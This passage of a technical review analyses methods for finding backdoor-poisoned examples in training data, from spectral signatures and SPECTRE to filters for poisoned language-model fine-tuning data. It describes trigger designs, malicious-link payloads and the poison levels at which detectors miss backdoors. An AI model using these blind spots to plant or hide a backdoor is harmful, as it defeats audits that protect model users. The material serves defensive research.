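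In the five cases with the most missed images, the backdoor had worked on fewer than 90% of marked test images before the removal, and in the case with 57 misses it had worked on only 74%. A network that has learned the mark less well probably separates the poisoned images less clearly. These misses did little harm. After retraining with the 57 images still in the data, the network misclassified 2.0% of the marked test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

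Their published statistics also allow a rough estimate of Δ/σ. For aeroplanes labelled as birds, adding the poisoned images moved the class average by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them, the two means were about 68 units apart, while the clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 units in their most variable direction. The separation was therefore about 4σ, and the same calculation for cars labelled as cats gives 5.6σ. Both are well below the 8.1σ that the guarantee requires with 500 poisoned images, yet the method missed only seven aeroplanes and no cars. By this estimate, the poison added 1.3σ² and 2.6σ² of variance, just enough to exceed the background's largest variance, which is roughly the point where the poison should begin to determine the leading eigenvector.

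Tran and colleagues then merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to make the background more varied. Two equal groups add a quarter of the squared distance between them to the variance, while a 5% cluster adds about 0.045 of its squared distance from the rest. To add more variance than the difference between cats and dogs, the poisoned cars would have to be at least 2.3 times as far from the pets as cats are from dogs. The method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. When they instead labelled marked pets as cars, it missed at most six.

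This result is encouraging, but it may depend heavily on the merged label. Training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to keep them separate in its late layers. A language model has to continue French and Python differently, so its activations will keep many such differences. Language-model data also has no class labels to divide the search, which is one reason why filters for it need other methods.

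### The gap below 500 images

When Hayase and colleagues repeated the experiment with trucks labelled as deer, the plain method did worse. It found 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250 and none of 125. In their summary, the method succeeds with about 512 or more poisoned images and fails with between 64 and 256. Below about 64, the backdoor itself became ineffective. An attacker could therefore poison enough images to install the backdoor but too few for the method to find.

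Failed searches also remove clean data. With 125 poisoned images, the method removed about 187 images, all of them clean. After retraining, the backdoor worked on 83% of marked test images, up from 63%. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the rise could be chance.

The plain method's performance also depended on the classes involved. For nine other pairs of classes, it found between 195 and 491 of the 500 images. With another kind of trigger, it found only 19 of 500, even though the backdoor worked 97.5% of the time. So a backdoor can be very effective without dominating the leading eigenvector.

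Hayase and colleagues trace these failures to the structure of the background of clean images, which varied far more along some directions than others. The direction that separated the poisoned images usually had low variance.

### Whitening

Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and a cluster with 5% of the examples lies 5 units away along the second direction. The cluster raises the variance along the second direction from 1 to about 2.2, but the variance along the first is 100, so the leading eigenvector points along the first direction and misses the cluster. Dividing each coordinate by the background's standard deviation in that direction makes the background's variance 1 in both directions. With the cluster included, the variance along the second direction is still about 2.2, so the leading eigenvector now points toward the cluster.

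This rescaling is whitening. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the background and μ its mean, whitening replaces each vector h with

Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ).

Whitening changes the squared separation from Δ² to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which measures distance in units of the background's spread. It helps most when the cluster lies along a direction in which ordinary examples hardly vary. If the cluster in the example were 5 units away along the first direction, it would be only half a standard deviation from the background after whitening, and it would be hard to find with any method that uses only these vectors.

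Σ should be the covariance of the clean examples, but nobody knows which examples are clean. Rescaling with the covariance of all the data instead gives the data a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, including the cluster's, so no eigenvector stands out. Distance from the centre can still reveal some unusual examples.

Robust covariance estimation tries to recover Σ from contaminated data. Hayase and colleagues' algorithm computes the covariance of all the examples, then looks for a quadratic function of the vectors, such as the squared distance along some direction, that varies more than it would for Gaussian data with that covariance. It discards the examples with the most extreme values of this function and repeats the process on the rest. When it finds no such function, it returns the current covariance.

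If the clean data follow a bell curve, this algorithm estimates their covariance with an error proportional to ε log(1/ε). But the guarantee needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, and at ε = 0.05, d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images.

Part of this requirement comes from the need for a fast algorithm. Hayase and colleagues note that an exponential-time method needs only a number of examples proportional to d, while there is evidence that polynomial-time methods need close to d². The planted clique problem has the same kind of gap, since the data can contain enough information to find the clique even when no known practical program can extract it.

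### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE, the method Hayase and colleagues built around this idea, first keeps only the k directions along which the class varies most. It then robustly estimates the clean mean and covariance within those k dimensions and whitens the data.

If k is too small, the cluster's direction can be discarded, as with any compression to the leading principal components. If k is too large, the retained directions include some where the clean data are far from bell-shaped, and the covariance estimate fails. One attack with 500 poisoned images required a k of at most 55, while another with 31 poisoned images required at least 85. With k fixed at 20, the method removed an average of 76.5% of the poisoned images across the attacks, but none in the worst case. With k fixed at 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case.

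SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it removes the k most suspicious images, computes the covariance of the rest, whitens all the images with it, and calculates their average outlier score. A high average suggests that the removed images were unusual, so SPECTRE keeps the k that gives the highest average. With k chosen this way, SPECTRE removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case, close to what the best possible k would have achieved. Repeating the calculation for every class also identified the poisoned class in all attacks that succeeded more than a third of the time.

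The theory offers little support for these values of k. With about 5,000 images and ε = 0.05, k²/ε² is less than the number of images only for k up to 3, ignoring constants. The evidence for the larger values is that they worked in the experiments.

The last step scores each whitened vector h. Let C be the covariance matrix of the whitened data, clean and poisoned together, and let ‖C‖ be its largest eigenvalue. The quantum entropy score is

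τ = hᵀQh / tr Q, where Q = exp(α(C − I)/(‖C‖ − 1)).

The name comes from an optimisation problem that Q solves. The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours the leading directions. With α = 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by k, so every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the leading eigenvector, which is what the plain method uses. Hayase and colleagues set α = 4, which gives the leading direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for a direction whose variance is still 1.

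The two extremes, scoring by the leading eigenvector and scoring by length, can both fail. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the leading eigenvector missed 118. The poisoned images varied along many directions, and the eigenvector pointed 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. In a weaker attack with 62 poisoned images, scoring by length missed 22, because the many irrelevant directions obscured the informative one. With α = 4, SPECTRE missed none of the 500 and five of the 62.

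On trucks labelled as deer, the two methods compare as follows:

| Poisoned images | Backdoor success with no defence | Found by the plain method | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

For this attack, SPECTRE failed only when there were too few poisoned images to create a backdoor. Much of the improvement came from robust estimation. With 250 poisoned images, the same procedure without whitening found 131. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 203, and using a robust estimate instead raised it to 249.

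When the attack was equally simple, SPECTRE found at least 118 of the 125 poisoned images in each of the nine other pairs of classes. With a harder attack, it found at most one of the 125 in three of those pairs. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer. Whitening can only amplify a difference that the recorded vectors still contain. Both methods' scores also fail against later attacks that separate the poisoned examples less clearly from the clean ones.

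### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests of spectral signatures have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, report that the method missed a simple backdoor on both of their image datasets. But they turned it into a yes-or-no test of the whole model, based on how far the top eigenvalue exceeded the rest, and ran it with untuned settings on clean reference images, which contain no poisoned cluster to find. Settings also matter on the method's original task. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that, for models of computer code, commonly used settings often did much worse than the best ones.

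*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested the plain method on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 0.934 when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%, barely better than chance. The backdoor worked 97% of the time at the highest rate. Tamang does not explain the drop in AUC.

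Much of the decline comes from how Tamang compares images across classes. Each image's score is its percentile rank within its own class, so the top tenth of every clean class looks as suspicious as the top tenth of the poisoned one. If a third of a class is poisoned, even a perfect ranking places some of the poisoned images at only the 67th percentile. The highest possible AUC therefore falls as the poisoned share rises:

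| Dataset | Poisoned share of the target class | Measured AUC | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| Chest X-rays | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| Chest X-rays | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

On the X-rays, the ranking within the poisoned class was almost perfect at every rate, including one with only 47 poisoned images among 1,261. The only real failure was on CIFAR-10 at 50%, probably because the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned means when half the class is poisoned. The method scores images by squared distance from that average, so both groups score about the same, even if the eigenvector separates them perfectly. The theorem by Tran and colleagues excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half. An auditor looking for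 a small cluster is unlikely to encounter it unless an earlier filter has removed so much other data that the cluster makes up half of what remains.

SPECTRE has performed less well against a wider range of attacks. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplied it with the poisoned class and the number of images to look for. It found an average of 86% of the poisoned images across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and 66% across nine attacks on each of two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the results for individual attacks ranged from 38% to 100%.

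Using 30 trusted clean images per class, Yang and colleagues' own method found more than 99.5% on average on all three datasets. For each suspect image, it calculates the weighted average of the trusted images' vectors that comes closest to the suspect's vector, then subtracts it. This removes ordinary variation, such as a deer's pose or colour, and leaves a remainder. The method then looks for a shift that many remainders in the same class share. Subtracting the plain average instead reduced the share found to 91% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Tiny ImageNet, so most of the benefit on the harder dataset came from adapting the comparison to each image.

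Trusted examples would also let an auditor whiten without robust estimation, but the auditor would need many of them. In 2,500 dimensions, if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 10,000 examples range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening with these estimates would raise the noise variance in some directions to 4, well above the 2.2 that the cluster reaches in the running example. With 250,000 trusted examples, the estimates would range from 0.81 to 1.21, and the noise variance would stay below 1.25.

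Even very accurate filters flag many clean examples when the cluster is a tiny share of the data. Yang and colleagues' method wrongly flagged an average of 0.23% of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet, its lowest rate across the three datasets. At that rate, a search of a million examples would flag about 2,300 clean ones along with the 250 targets.

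## Choosing an algorithm when cluster sizes are very unequal

Spectral clustering first computes eigenvectors and then groups the examples, usually with the k-means algorithm. The grouping step can miss a small cluster even when an eigenvector shows it clearly.

### How k-means loses a small group

k-means starts with k centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to make the total squared distance between examples and their centres as small as possible. For two groups of N₁ and N₂ examples with averages μ₁ and μ₂, this is equivalent to making

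N₁N₂‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

as large as possible, as He (2024) points out in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*. For a given distance between the averages, the product is largest when the groups are equal in size, so k-means favours equal groups.

In the running example at n = 10,000, the members' average score along the leading eigenvector is about 5.9 standard deviations above the background's. Cutting off the cluster gives groups of about 270 and 9,730 examples, with averages 5.7 apart. The product of the two group sizes and the squared gap between their averages, which k-means maximises, is then about 85 million. Cutting through the background half a standard deviation above its average gives groups of about 3,260 and 6,740, with averages only 2 apart, but raises the product to about 89 million. The best k-means solution therefore groups the 250 members with about 3,000 ordinary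 examples. A run that happens to start with one centre among the members will find the cluster, but only because it gets stuck on the second-best solution.

When a single eigenvector shows the cluster, the auditor doesn't need k-means. Taking every example that scores more than three standard deviations above the background on that eigenvector would return about 249 of the cluster's 250 members and 13 non-members.

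k-means also needs the right eigenvectors. A program that looks for ten clusters typically computes about ten eigenvectors, and large groups such as languages or file formats may take all ten.

The usual error rate hides these failures. A method that misses all 250 members mislabels only 2.5% of 10,000 examples, or 0.025% of a million. *Kernelised Covariance Matrices, Dimension Reduction and Imbalanced Spectral Clustering* (Dong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the error rate in the worst cluster, which would be 100% here. *Recovering Small Communities in the Planted Partition Model* (Gösgens and Dreveton, 2025) instead uses the correlation, across all pairs of examples, between being grouped together in the true grouping and being grouped together in the found one. Picking 250 of the 10,000 examples at random would label 95% of the 10,000 correctly but have a correlation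 of about zero. A list with 200 members and 50 non-members would have a correlation of 0.64.

One remedy is to ask for many more groups than expected and then merge similar ones. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with three groups of very different sizes. K-means got the groups wrong with three centres, but with six it found both small groups and split the large one into four pieces. The Pythia experiment also divided its data finely, using 400 clusters for 10,000 predictions, an average of 25 per cluster. At that scale a cluster of 250 may end up in ten pieces, so the result depends on how the pieces are merged.

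Methods that cut a graph in two have a similar bias. Spectral clustering with the graph Laplacian approximately minimises the ratio cut, which is the total weight of the edges between the two sides multiplied by (1/N₁ + 1/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples on each side. Aksoylar, Qian and Saligrama (2016), in *Clustering and Community Detection with Imbalanced Clusters*, work out when an even split has a lower ratio cut than the true one. If the cluster is a fraction y of the data, the true split has the lower ratio cut only when the total weight of the edges it cuts is less than 4y(1 − y) times that of the even split. For a cluster of 250 examples among 10,000, it must cut less than 9.75% as much weight.

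The ratio cut equals n times the average weight of the pairs it separates. In the planted-cluster model, every pair has the same expected weight unless both examples are in the cluster. Separating the cluster from the other examples therefore scores no better on average than any other cut that leaves the cluster whole, and some of the many possible cuts will score better by chance. Normalised cut, a common variant, measures each side by its total edge weight instead of its number of examples, which slightly favours the cluster because of its internal links.

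### Keeping only distant pairs

The covariance matrix is an average over pairs of examples:

(1/2n²) Σ (x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ.

If two examples belong to the same group, subtracting one from the other cancels the group's mean and leaves only noise. With 250 members among 10,000 examples, about 95% of pairs are of this kind. Dong and colleagues try to drop them. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
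2. Keep only the pairs whose squared distance is at least 2σ²d + Δ²/2, halfway between the averages for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.
3. Compute the covariance from these pairs and find its leading directions.
4. Apply a matching transformation to the examples, project them onto those directions and run k-means.

If the second step could identify the pairs perfectly, the noise in the data matrix would fall from the order of σ√(d + n) to σ√(d + r), where r is the number of examples outside the largest group. In the running example at n = 1,000,000, r is 250 and the noise would fall by a factor of about 19.

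The ideal transformation also corrects the bias of k-means. It leaves the distances between group averages unchanged but multiplies the spread within a group of N examples by √(1 − N/n). At n = 10,000, the background's spread would shrink to 16% of its original size, while the cluster's would hardly change. Splitting the background would then do little to reduce the k-means objective.

In practice, the filter has to use a noisy distance to classify each pair of examples as coming from the same group or from different groups. In the running example, the average squared distance is 5,050σ² for pairs from different groups and 5,000σ² for pairs from the same group, with a standard deviation of about 141σ². The filter would keep 57% of the pairs from different groups and 43% of the pairs from the same group, so it would remove very little noise.

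Dong and colleagues show that the filter becomes useless if Δ is much smaller than σd^(1/4). Because ρ/s equals Δ²/(σ²√d), the filter can help only if ρ is at least comparable to s. The eigenvector limit is ρ > s√n/m, so the filter can lower that limit only for clusters with fewer than about √n members.

The full theorem asks for more. It adds terms that grow with log n and with d/m, and multiplies the total by an unstated constant. With a constant of 1, the smallest ρ for a cluster of 250 in 2,500 dimensions would be:

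| n | Distant pairs | Leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9s | 0.4s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6s | 4s |
| 155,000,000 | 5.3s | 50s |

The method therefore looks promising for very large datasets, though close-pair search also starts to work at about ρ = 5s.

A smooth filter fails even where the hard cutoff works. An obvious choice gives each pair the weight 1 − exp(−D²/2τ²), which is one minus a Gaussian kernel, where D is the distance between the examples and τ sets the scale. In high dimensions the squared distances for the two kinds of pairs differ by only a small percentage (1% in the running example), and a smooth function cannot change much over such a small range. Dong and colleagues' bound implies that in that example the average weights for the two kinds of pairs would differ by at most 0.004 for any τ, compared with 0.14 for the hard cutoff.

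Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 4,096 examples and 128 dimensions. In the two-group tests, the smaller group had 2,048, 512, 128 or 32 members. In the five-group tests, the largest group had at least 3,584 members except in one balanced case, and the smallest had as few as two. They tried 13 separations from 2σ to 64σ, with eight runs at each. The method performed about as well as k-means on the ordinary leading directions when the groups were equal, but it succeeded at much smaller separations than k-means when they were unequal, and its advantage grew with the imbalance.

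Some of that advantage probably came from helping k-means, because the ordinary eigenvector limit for a group of 128 in these data is only 2.4σ. The simulations also favoured the method by giving it the true values of σ and Δ and a background with equal noise in every direction. Real text may not have a single dominant group. If the largest group holds 30% of the data, r is 0.7n, and no filter could reduce the noise by more than 16%.

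### Removing the large clusters first

When several large clusters hide a small one, an auditor can find the large clusters, remove them and search what remains. Ailon, Chen and Xu (2013) proposed this in *Breaking the Small Cluster Barrier of Graph Clustering*. Earlier theorems guaranteed success only if every cluster in a graph of n nodes had at least about √n members, so a few tiny clusters could void the guarantee for the large ones. Ailon and colleagues proved that an optimisation method can recover the large clusters and ignore the small ones, provided no cluster has an intermediate size. Removing the large clusters leaves a smaller graph with a lower size limit, so the next round can find smaller clusters.

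Mukherjee, Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model With Application to Clustering*, removed the condition on intermediate sizes. Their algorithm, which needs to know the link probabilities, works as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random into several parts, and estimate the size of the largest cluster from how many links individual nodes have.
2. Use the links between two of the parts to compute leading singular vectors, which play the role of eigenvectors here, and project the nodes of one part onto them.
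3. Pick a node at random and collect all the nodes that land close to it.
4. Treat the collected nodes as voters, and accept every node in another part that has enough links to them.
5. Use the accepted nodes to find the cluster's remaining members in the same way.
6. Remove the cluster and start again.

The voters don't all have to come from the same cluster, as long as many do and no other cluster contributes more than a tenth as many. The random split lets the algorithm choose the voters using one set of links and test other nodes using different links, so a node that got in by chance in one step has no advantage in the next.

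If p is the probability of a link inside a cluster and q the probability elsewhere, the theorem requires the largest cluster to have at least

2¹³ · √(p(1 − q)n) · log n/(p − q)

members. For 10,000 nodes with link probabilities of 50% and 16%, that is 14 million members. The theorem therefore describes how the limit grows with n and gives no usable size for a real search.

The algorithm did much better in experiments than the theorem suggests. In a graph with one cluster of 12,000 nodes and three of 100, it found the large cluster, removed it and then recovered the other three. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the small clusters have fewer nodes than the square root of the graph's total, which is about 111. But with link probabilities of 85% and 15%, the small clusters had a signal ratio of 1.8 from the start, so an eigenvector could have revealed them without this step. Removing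 the large cluster raised the ratio to 11.

The new algorithm also missed clusters that an older method could find. On 1,100 nodes in clusters of 800, 200, 80 and 20, it recovered only the largest, while a version of Ailon and colleagues' method recovered all four. On clusters of 500, 150, 70 and 30, the older method returned part of the second cluster as if it were complete. The new algorithm returned the largest cluster correctly and then stopped, which is safer for an auditor than reporting a partial cluster as complete.

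Whether a search can recover a cluster depends on how densely the cluster is linked as well as on its size. *Relative Density and Exact Recovery in Heterogeneous Stochastic Block Models* (Jalali, Han and colleagues, 2018) identifies the product of a cluster's size and its excess link probability as one of the deciding quantities. This product corresponds to ρm, the cluster's eigenvalue. A small, tightly linked cluster can therefore be found before a large, loose one. Jalali, Han and colleagues prove that a few clusters with only about √(log n) members can be recoverable if they are dense enough.

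In the running example at n = 1,000,000, the auditor would have to remove about 94% of the data to raise the signal ratio from 0.25 to 1. Each group they remove must itself be detectable, and if ρ = s, the first would need more than 1,000 members. Examples that belong to no large group stay in the data. Removing groups may also remove members of the target cluster, for instance if some of the poisoned documents are in French and the auditor removes all French text. Subtracting the French group's average vector from its documents would keep those members in the data, but n would stay the same, so the noise edge would not move.

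### Growing a cluster from one example

Local clustering searches only the neighbourhood of one starting example. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, built such a method on an existing algorithm and applied it to a small Pythia model. The method links each example to its 45 nearest neighbours, with larger weights for closer neighbours. It then uses a random walk along these links that jumps back to the starting example with a probability of 0.001 at each step. An example's personalised PageRank is the share of time the walk spends there, which is high for examples with many short routes to the start.

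The method then ranks the examples by PageRank and considers the top two, the top three and so on as candidate clusters. It picks the set S with the lowest conductance,

w(S, S̄)/min(vol(S), vol(S̄)),

where w(S, S̄) is the total weight of the links between S and the rest of the graph S̄, and vol adds up the weights of all links at each example in a set. A conductance near 0 means that almost all of the links stay inside S.

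Andersen, Chung and Lang, who devised the underlying algorithm, proved that for many starting points inside a set with low conductance φ, it finds a set with conductance at most on the order of √(φ log n). Its running time depends on the size of the neighbourhood it explores rather than on n, although building the graph requires a search for every node's nearest neighbours.

The cluster in the running example is too diffuse for this guarantee to apply. At n = 10,000, about 12 of a member's 50 nearest neighbours are also in the cluster, so its conductance is about 0.76, compared with 0.975 for a random set of the same size. At n = 1,000,000, the conductance is about 0.99. A much tighter cluster, with ρ = 5s, has conductance close to zero.

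The other difficulty is that most random starts land in the dense main body of the data, where the best candidate is usually everything the walk has reached. If the candidate contains more than 99% of the ranked examples, Gordon and colleagues reject it and exclude its examples from later searches. If it contains fewer than 20 examples, they treat the starting example as isolated and exclude only that one. Otherwise they accept the cluster, remove its members and choose a new start. They stop when fewer than 0.1% of the examples remain.

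This procedure works well for groups at the edge of the data but may discard a cluster inside the main body. With the paper's settings, each walk ranks roughly 10,000 examples. A walk that starts near a diffuse cluster could rank all its members and, if rejected, exclude them all at once. In a dataset of 10,000, a single rejection could end the search. An auditor who already has one suspicious example can avoid much of this risk by starting there.

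A simpler local rule suits very sparse graphs. Gösgens and Dreveton keep only the links in at least two triangles and treat each connected piece as a cluster. They prove that this recovers communities with only about log n members if links between communities are rare enough. Like close-pair search, the rule needs no estimate of the cluster's size.

### Allowing clusters to overlap

The methods above put each example in at most one group, but a document can fit several. A poisoned document may also be a recipe and be written in French. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over ten topics and the algorithm groups by topic, each group gets about 25 of them, and the poisoned documents don't show up as a cluster.

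Dictionary learning, a method for finding sparse overlapping parts, describes each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a shared list:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with most of the coefficients a_k equal to zero.

The algorithm alternates between choosing coefficients for the current directions and improving the directions using those coefficients. A penalty α on the size of the coefficients keeps most of them at zero. Gradient Atoms, which sorted training gradients into 500 components, works similarly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features, has a similar aim.

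In the running example, suppose one direction in the list matches the cluster's displacement. After scaling to unit length, members have an average component of 0.14 along it, while background examples average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the simplest version of the penalty, an example uses the direction only if its component exceeds α. Setting α = 0.08 would therefore select nearly all members and almost no background examples, but with α = 0.2, hardly any members would use the direction.

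Finding that direction without labels is much harder. The direction explains only about 2% of each member's squared length, or 5 units across all 250 members. A direction that matches five exact copies of a single document explains just as much. An algorithm with a limited number of directions may therefore use them for duplicates, boilerplate and common topics. The result also depends on the starting point, the penalty and the number of directions.

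Methods that allow clusters to overlap can keep other groups from absorbing the poisoned examples, but they don't add the signal needed to detect them. If the background is pure noise, the evidence that small clusters are hard to find applies to these methods too.

### Shrinking the pool

Outside information can lower the limit much more than changing the algorithm can. If an auditor can narrow a million examples to 10,000 without losing any of the 250 targets, λ rises from 0.25 to 2.5. For imperfect filters, the earlier rule multiplies λ by g/√f, where g is the fraction of targets kept and f is the fraction of everything else kept. Here f is about 1%, so the cluster stays above the eigenvector limit if the filter keeps more than 40% of the targets.

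The safest filters use information from outside the similarity matrix, such as a document's source or date. If the auditor instead kept the 10,000 examples with the highest total similarity to all the others, many would be there because of chance resemblances. Those resemblances would also appear in the smaller matrix and could produce an eigenvector of their own. To avoid this, the auditor could adapt Mukherjee and colleagues' random split, choosing examples by their similarity to one part of the data and testing them by their similarity to another.

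### Searching with known members

Suppose the auditor knows t members and ranks every other example by its average similarity to them. The other members average ρ above the background, and the noise in each average is s/√t. Among n background examples, the highest average will be about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. A typical member therefore ranks above all of the background if

t > 2(s/ρ)² log n.

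With ρ = s, this requires 19 known members for 10,000 examples, 28 for a million and 38 for 155 million. The number grows with log n and doesn't depend on the cluster's size.

The same kind of formula appears in a problem Mukherjee and colleagues study, where an unreliable oracle answers whether two items belong to the same cluster. If each answer is right with probability ½ + δ/2, a majority vote over about (log n)/δ² known members of a cluster is enough to classify all the other items.

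For similarities computed from vectors, the formula is too optimistic. Averaging over known members reduces their noise but not the candidate's own. In the running example, members stand out by

Δ²/(σ√(Δ² + dσ²/t))

standard deviations, which never exceeds Δ/σ, or 7.1, however many members the auditor knows. Ranking a typical member above all of a million background examples then takes about 62 known members instead of 28.

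Far fewer known members are enough to produce a list that an auditor can read. With ten known members and a million examples, about 64 examples would score more than four standard deviations above the background, and half of them would be members. The auditor could read those 64, add the confirmed members to the original ten for a total of about 42, and rank the examples again.

If the initial list of known members contains mistakes, the auditor needs a longer list. When only a fraction a of the listed members are genuine, the signal is multiplied by a, and under the planted-cluster model the list must be 1/a² times as long. If one in five is a mistake, the auditor needs about 44 listed members instead of 28. The known members must also represent the whole cluster. Ten poisoned documents from one website may lead the auditor to other pages from that website instead of to the rest of the poisoned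 documents.

The choice of method depends mainly on what the auditor knows and how the background is structured:

| Situation | Method | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster in an even background | Leading eigenvector, then its most extreme entries | ρm > s√n |
| One dominant background group and a cluster smaller than √n | Keep only distant pairs | Δ of at least about σd^(1/4), plus logarithmic terms |
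| Several large clusters hide a smaller one | Find and remove the large ones, then repeat | ρm > s√n at each round, with n counting only the remaining examples |
| Most of a member's nearest neighbours are fellow members | Personalised PageRank and a conductance cut | Conductance close to zero |
| A few pairs are exceptionally similar | Close-pair search | ρ > 2s√(log n) for a typical pair |
| Examples combine several behaviours | Sparse overlapping parts | No simple formula; the shared direction must stand out from noise and duplicates |
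| Source, date or format narrows the search | Shrink the pool | λg/√f > 1 |
| The auditor knows t members | Rank by average similarity to them | t > 2(s/ρ)² log n, and more for vectors |

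## Filtering poisoned examples from language-model training data

No study appears to have measured the √n limit on a language model's gradients. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor in fine-tuning data and count how many poisoned examples a filter finds. In most of these experiments, the poisoned examples make up at least 1% of the data and closely resemble each other, so they are much easier to find than 250 documents in a pretraining set.

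### Clustering output-layer gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, built a filter called GraCeFul. They tested it with two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, on four question-answering datasets: WebQA, with 3,401 examples, and three others with 5,000 each. They poisoned 10% of each dataset by adding a trigger to the prompt and an invitation to click a malicious link after the correct answer. The trigger was either rare letter pairs such as "cf", an out-of-place sentence, or two ordinary words in different parts of the prompt.

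The filter runs before fine-tuning, on a model that has never seen the trigger:

1. Compute each example's gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token.
2. Rewrite the gradient as a sum of waves and keep the 1/64 with the lowest frequencies.
3. Reduce the result to 32 principal components.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

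On Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples in the three larger datasets and 87% to 89% in WebQA. Judging by the published scores, it flagged no clean examples in any of the 12 tests. The roughly 40 poisoned examples left in WebQA were too few to install the backdoor.

Wu and colleagues also ran an older filter that clusters activations. It caught every poisoned example but also flagged many clean ones, including about 2,000 of the 4,500 in one test. The two filters use different clustering algorithms, which may account for part of the gap. *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on image classifiers. The paper's method compares gradients with respect to activations and needs at least one image per class that is known to be clean. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught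 an average of 97% of the poisoned images, while spectral signatures caught 11%.

GraCeFul probably works because of the poisoned replies rather than the triggers. The clean answers average about five tokens, and every poisoned reply ends with the same longer phrase about the link. The model assigns this phrase a low probability, so it produces large, nearly identical error signals across the poisoned examples. Their gradients should therefore have a very high excess similarity ρ. Wu and colleagues found that the last attention layer worked about as well as the output layer, but with the first attention layer, the backdoor still worked 60% to 99% of the time after filtering.

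These tests are far above the eigenvector limit. With 500 poisoned examples among 5,000, m/√n is 7.1, so the leading eigenvector would reveal the cluster if ρ/s were above 0.14. The choice of clustering algorithm hardly matters when the cluster is this easy to find. On one dataset, Wu and colleagues replaced their algorithm with k-means and then with spectral clustering, and both also reduced the backdoor's success to zero.

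### Smaller clusters and several triggers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested GraCeFul in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, using samples of 10,000 examples from each of two Chinese–English translation datasets. The poisoned translations ended with a fixed phrase such as "Get out of my way!" Judging by the published scores, one attack produced a single group containing about 5% of the examples. The other two attacks each produced three groups, each with its own trigger and about 2% of the examples.

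GraCeFul caught 98% and 99% of the single group of 500. With three groups of about 200, it caught between 34% and 100%. One attack used pairs of interjections, such as "well" and "oh", as triggers. In three tests of this attack, including one on question answering, GraCeFul caught 34.0%, 66.7% and 100%, almost exactly one, two and three thirds. Since it always makes two clusters, it probably left whole groups in the cluster it treated as clean. It also flagged 2% to 4% of the clean translations and 17% to 21% of the clean question-answering examples.

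Chen and colleagues' own method, RFTC, uses the text of the replies rather than gradients. A small reference model translates each input, and RFTC marks an example as suspicious if any sentence in its training reply shares too few word pairs with the reference translation. It then represents each suspicious reply by its word counts, giving more weight to rare words, and groups the replies with k-means. Ordinary replies vary more than poisoned ones, so RFTC keeps the cluster whose members lie furthest from their centre on average and removes the other suspicious examples.

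They also tested the clustering step alone at three poison levels, with n held at 10,000:

| Poisoned examples per group | m/√n | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 98–99% | 0% |
| 200 | 2 | 33–99% | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 68–100% | 23–44% |

Clustering became unreliable as the groups shrank, which the theory predicts, but k-means and the rule for choosing the clean cluster may have caused some of the failures. The vectors are word counts, so the results don't show where a gradient kernel would fail.

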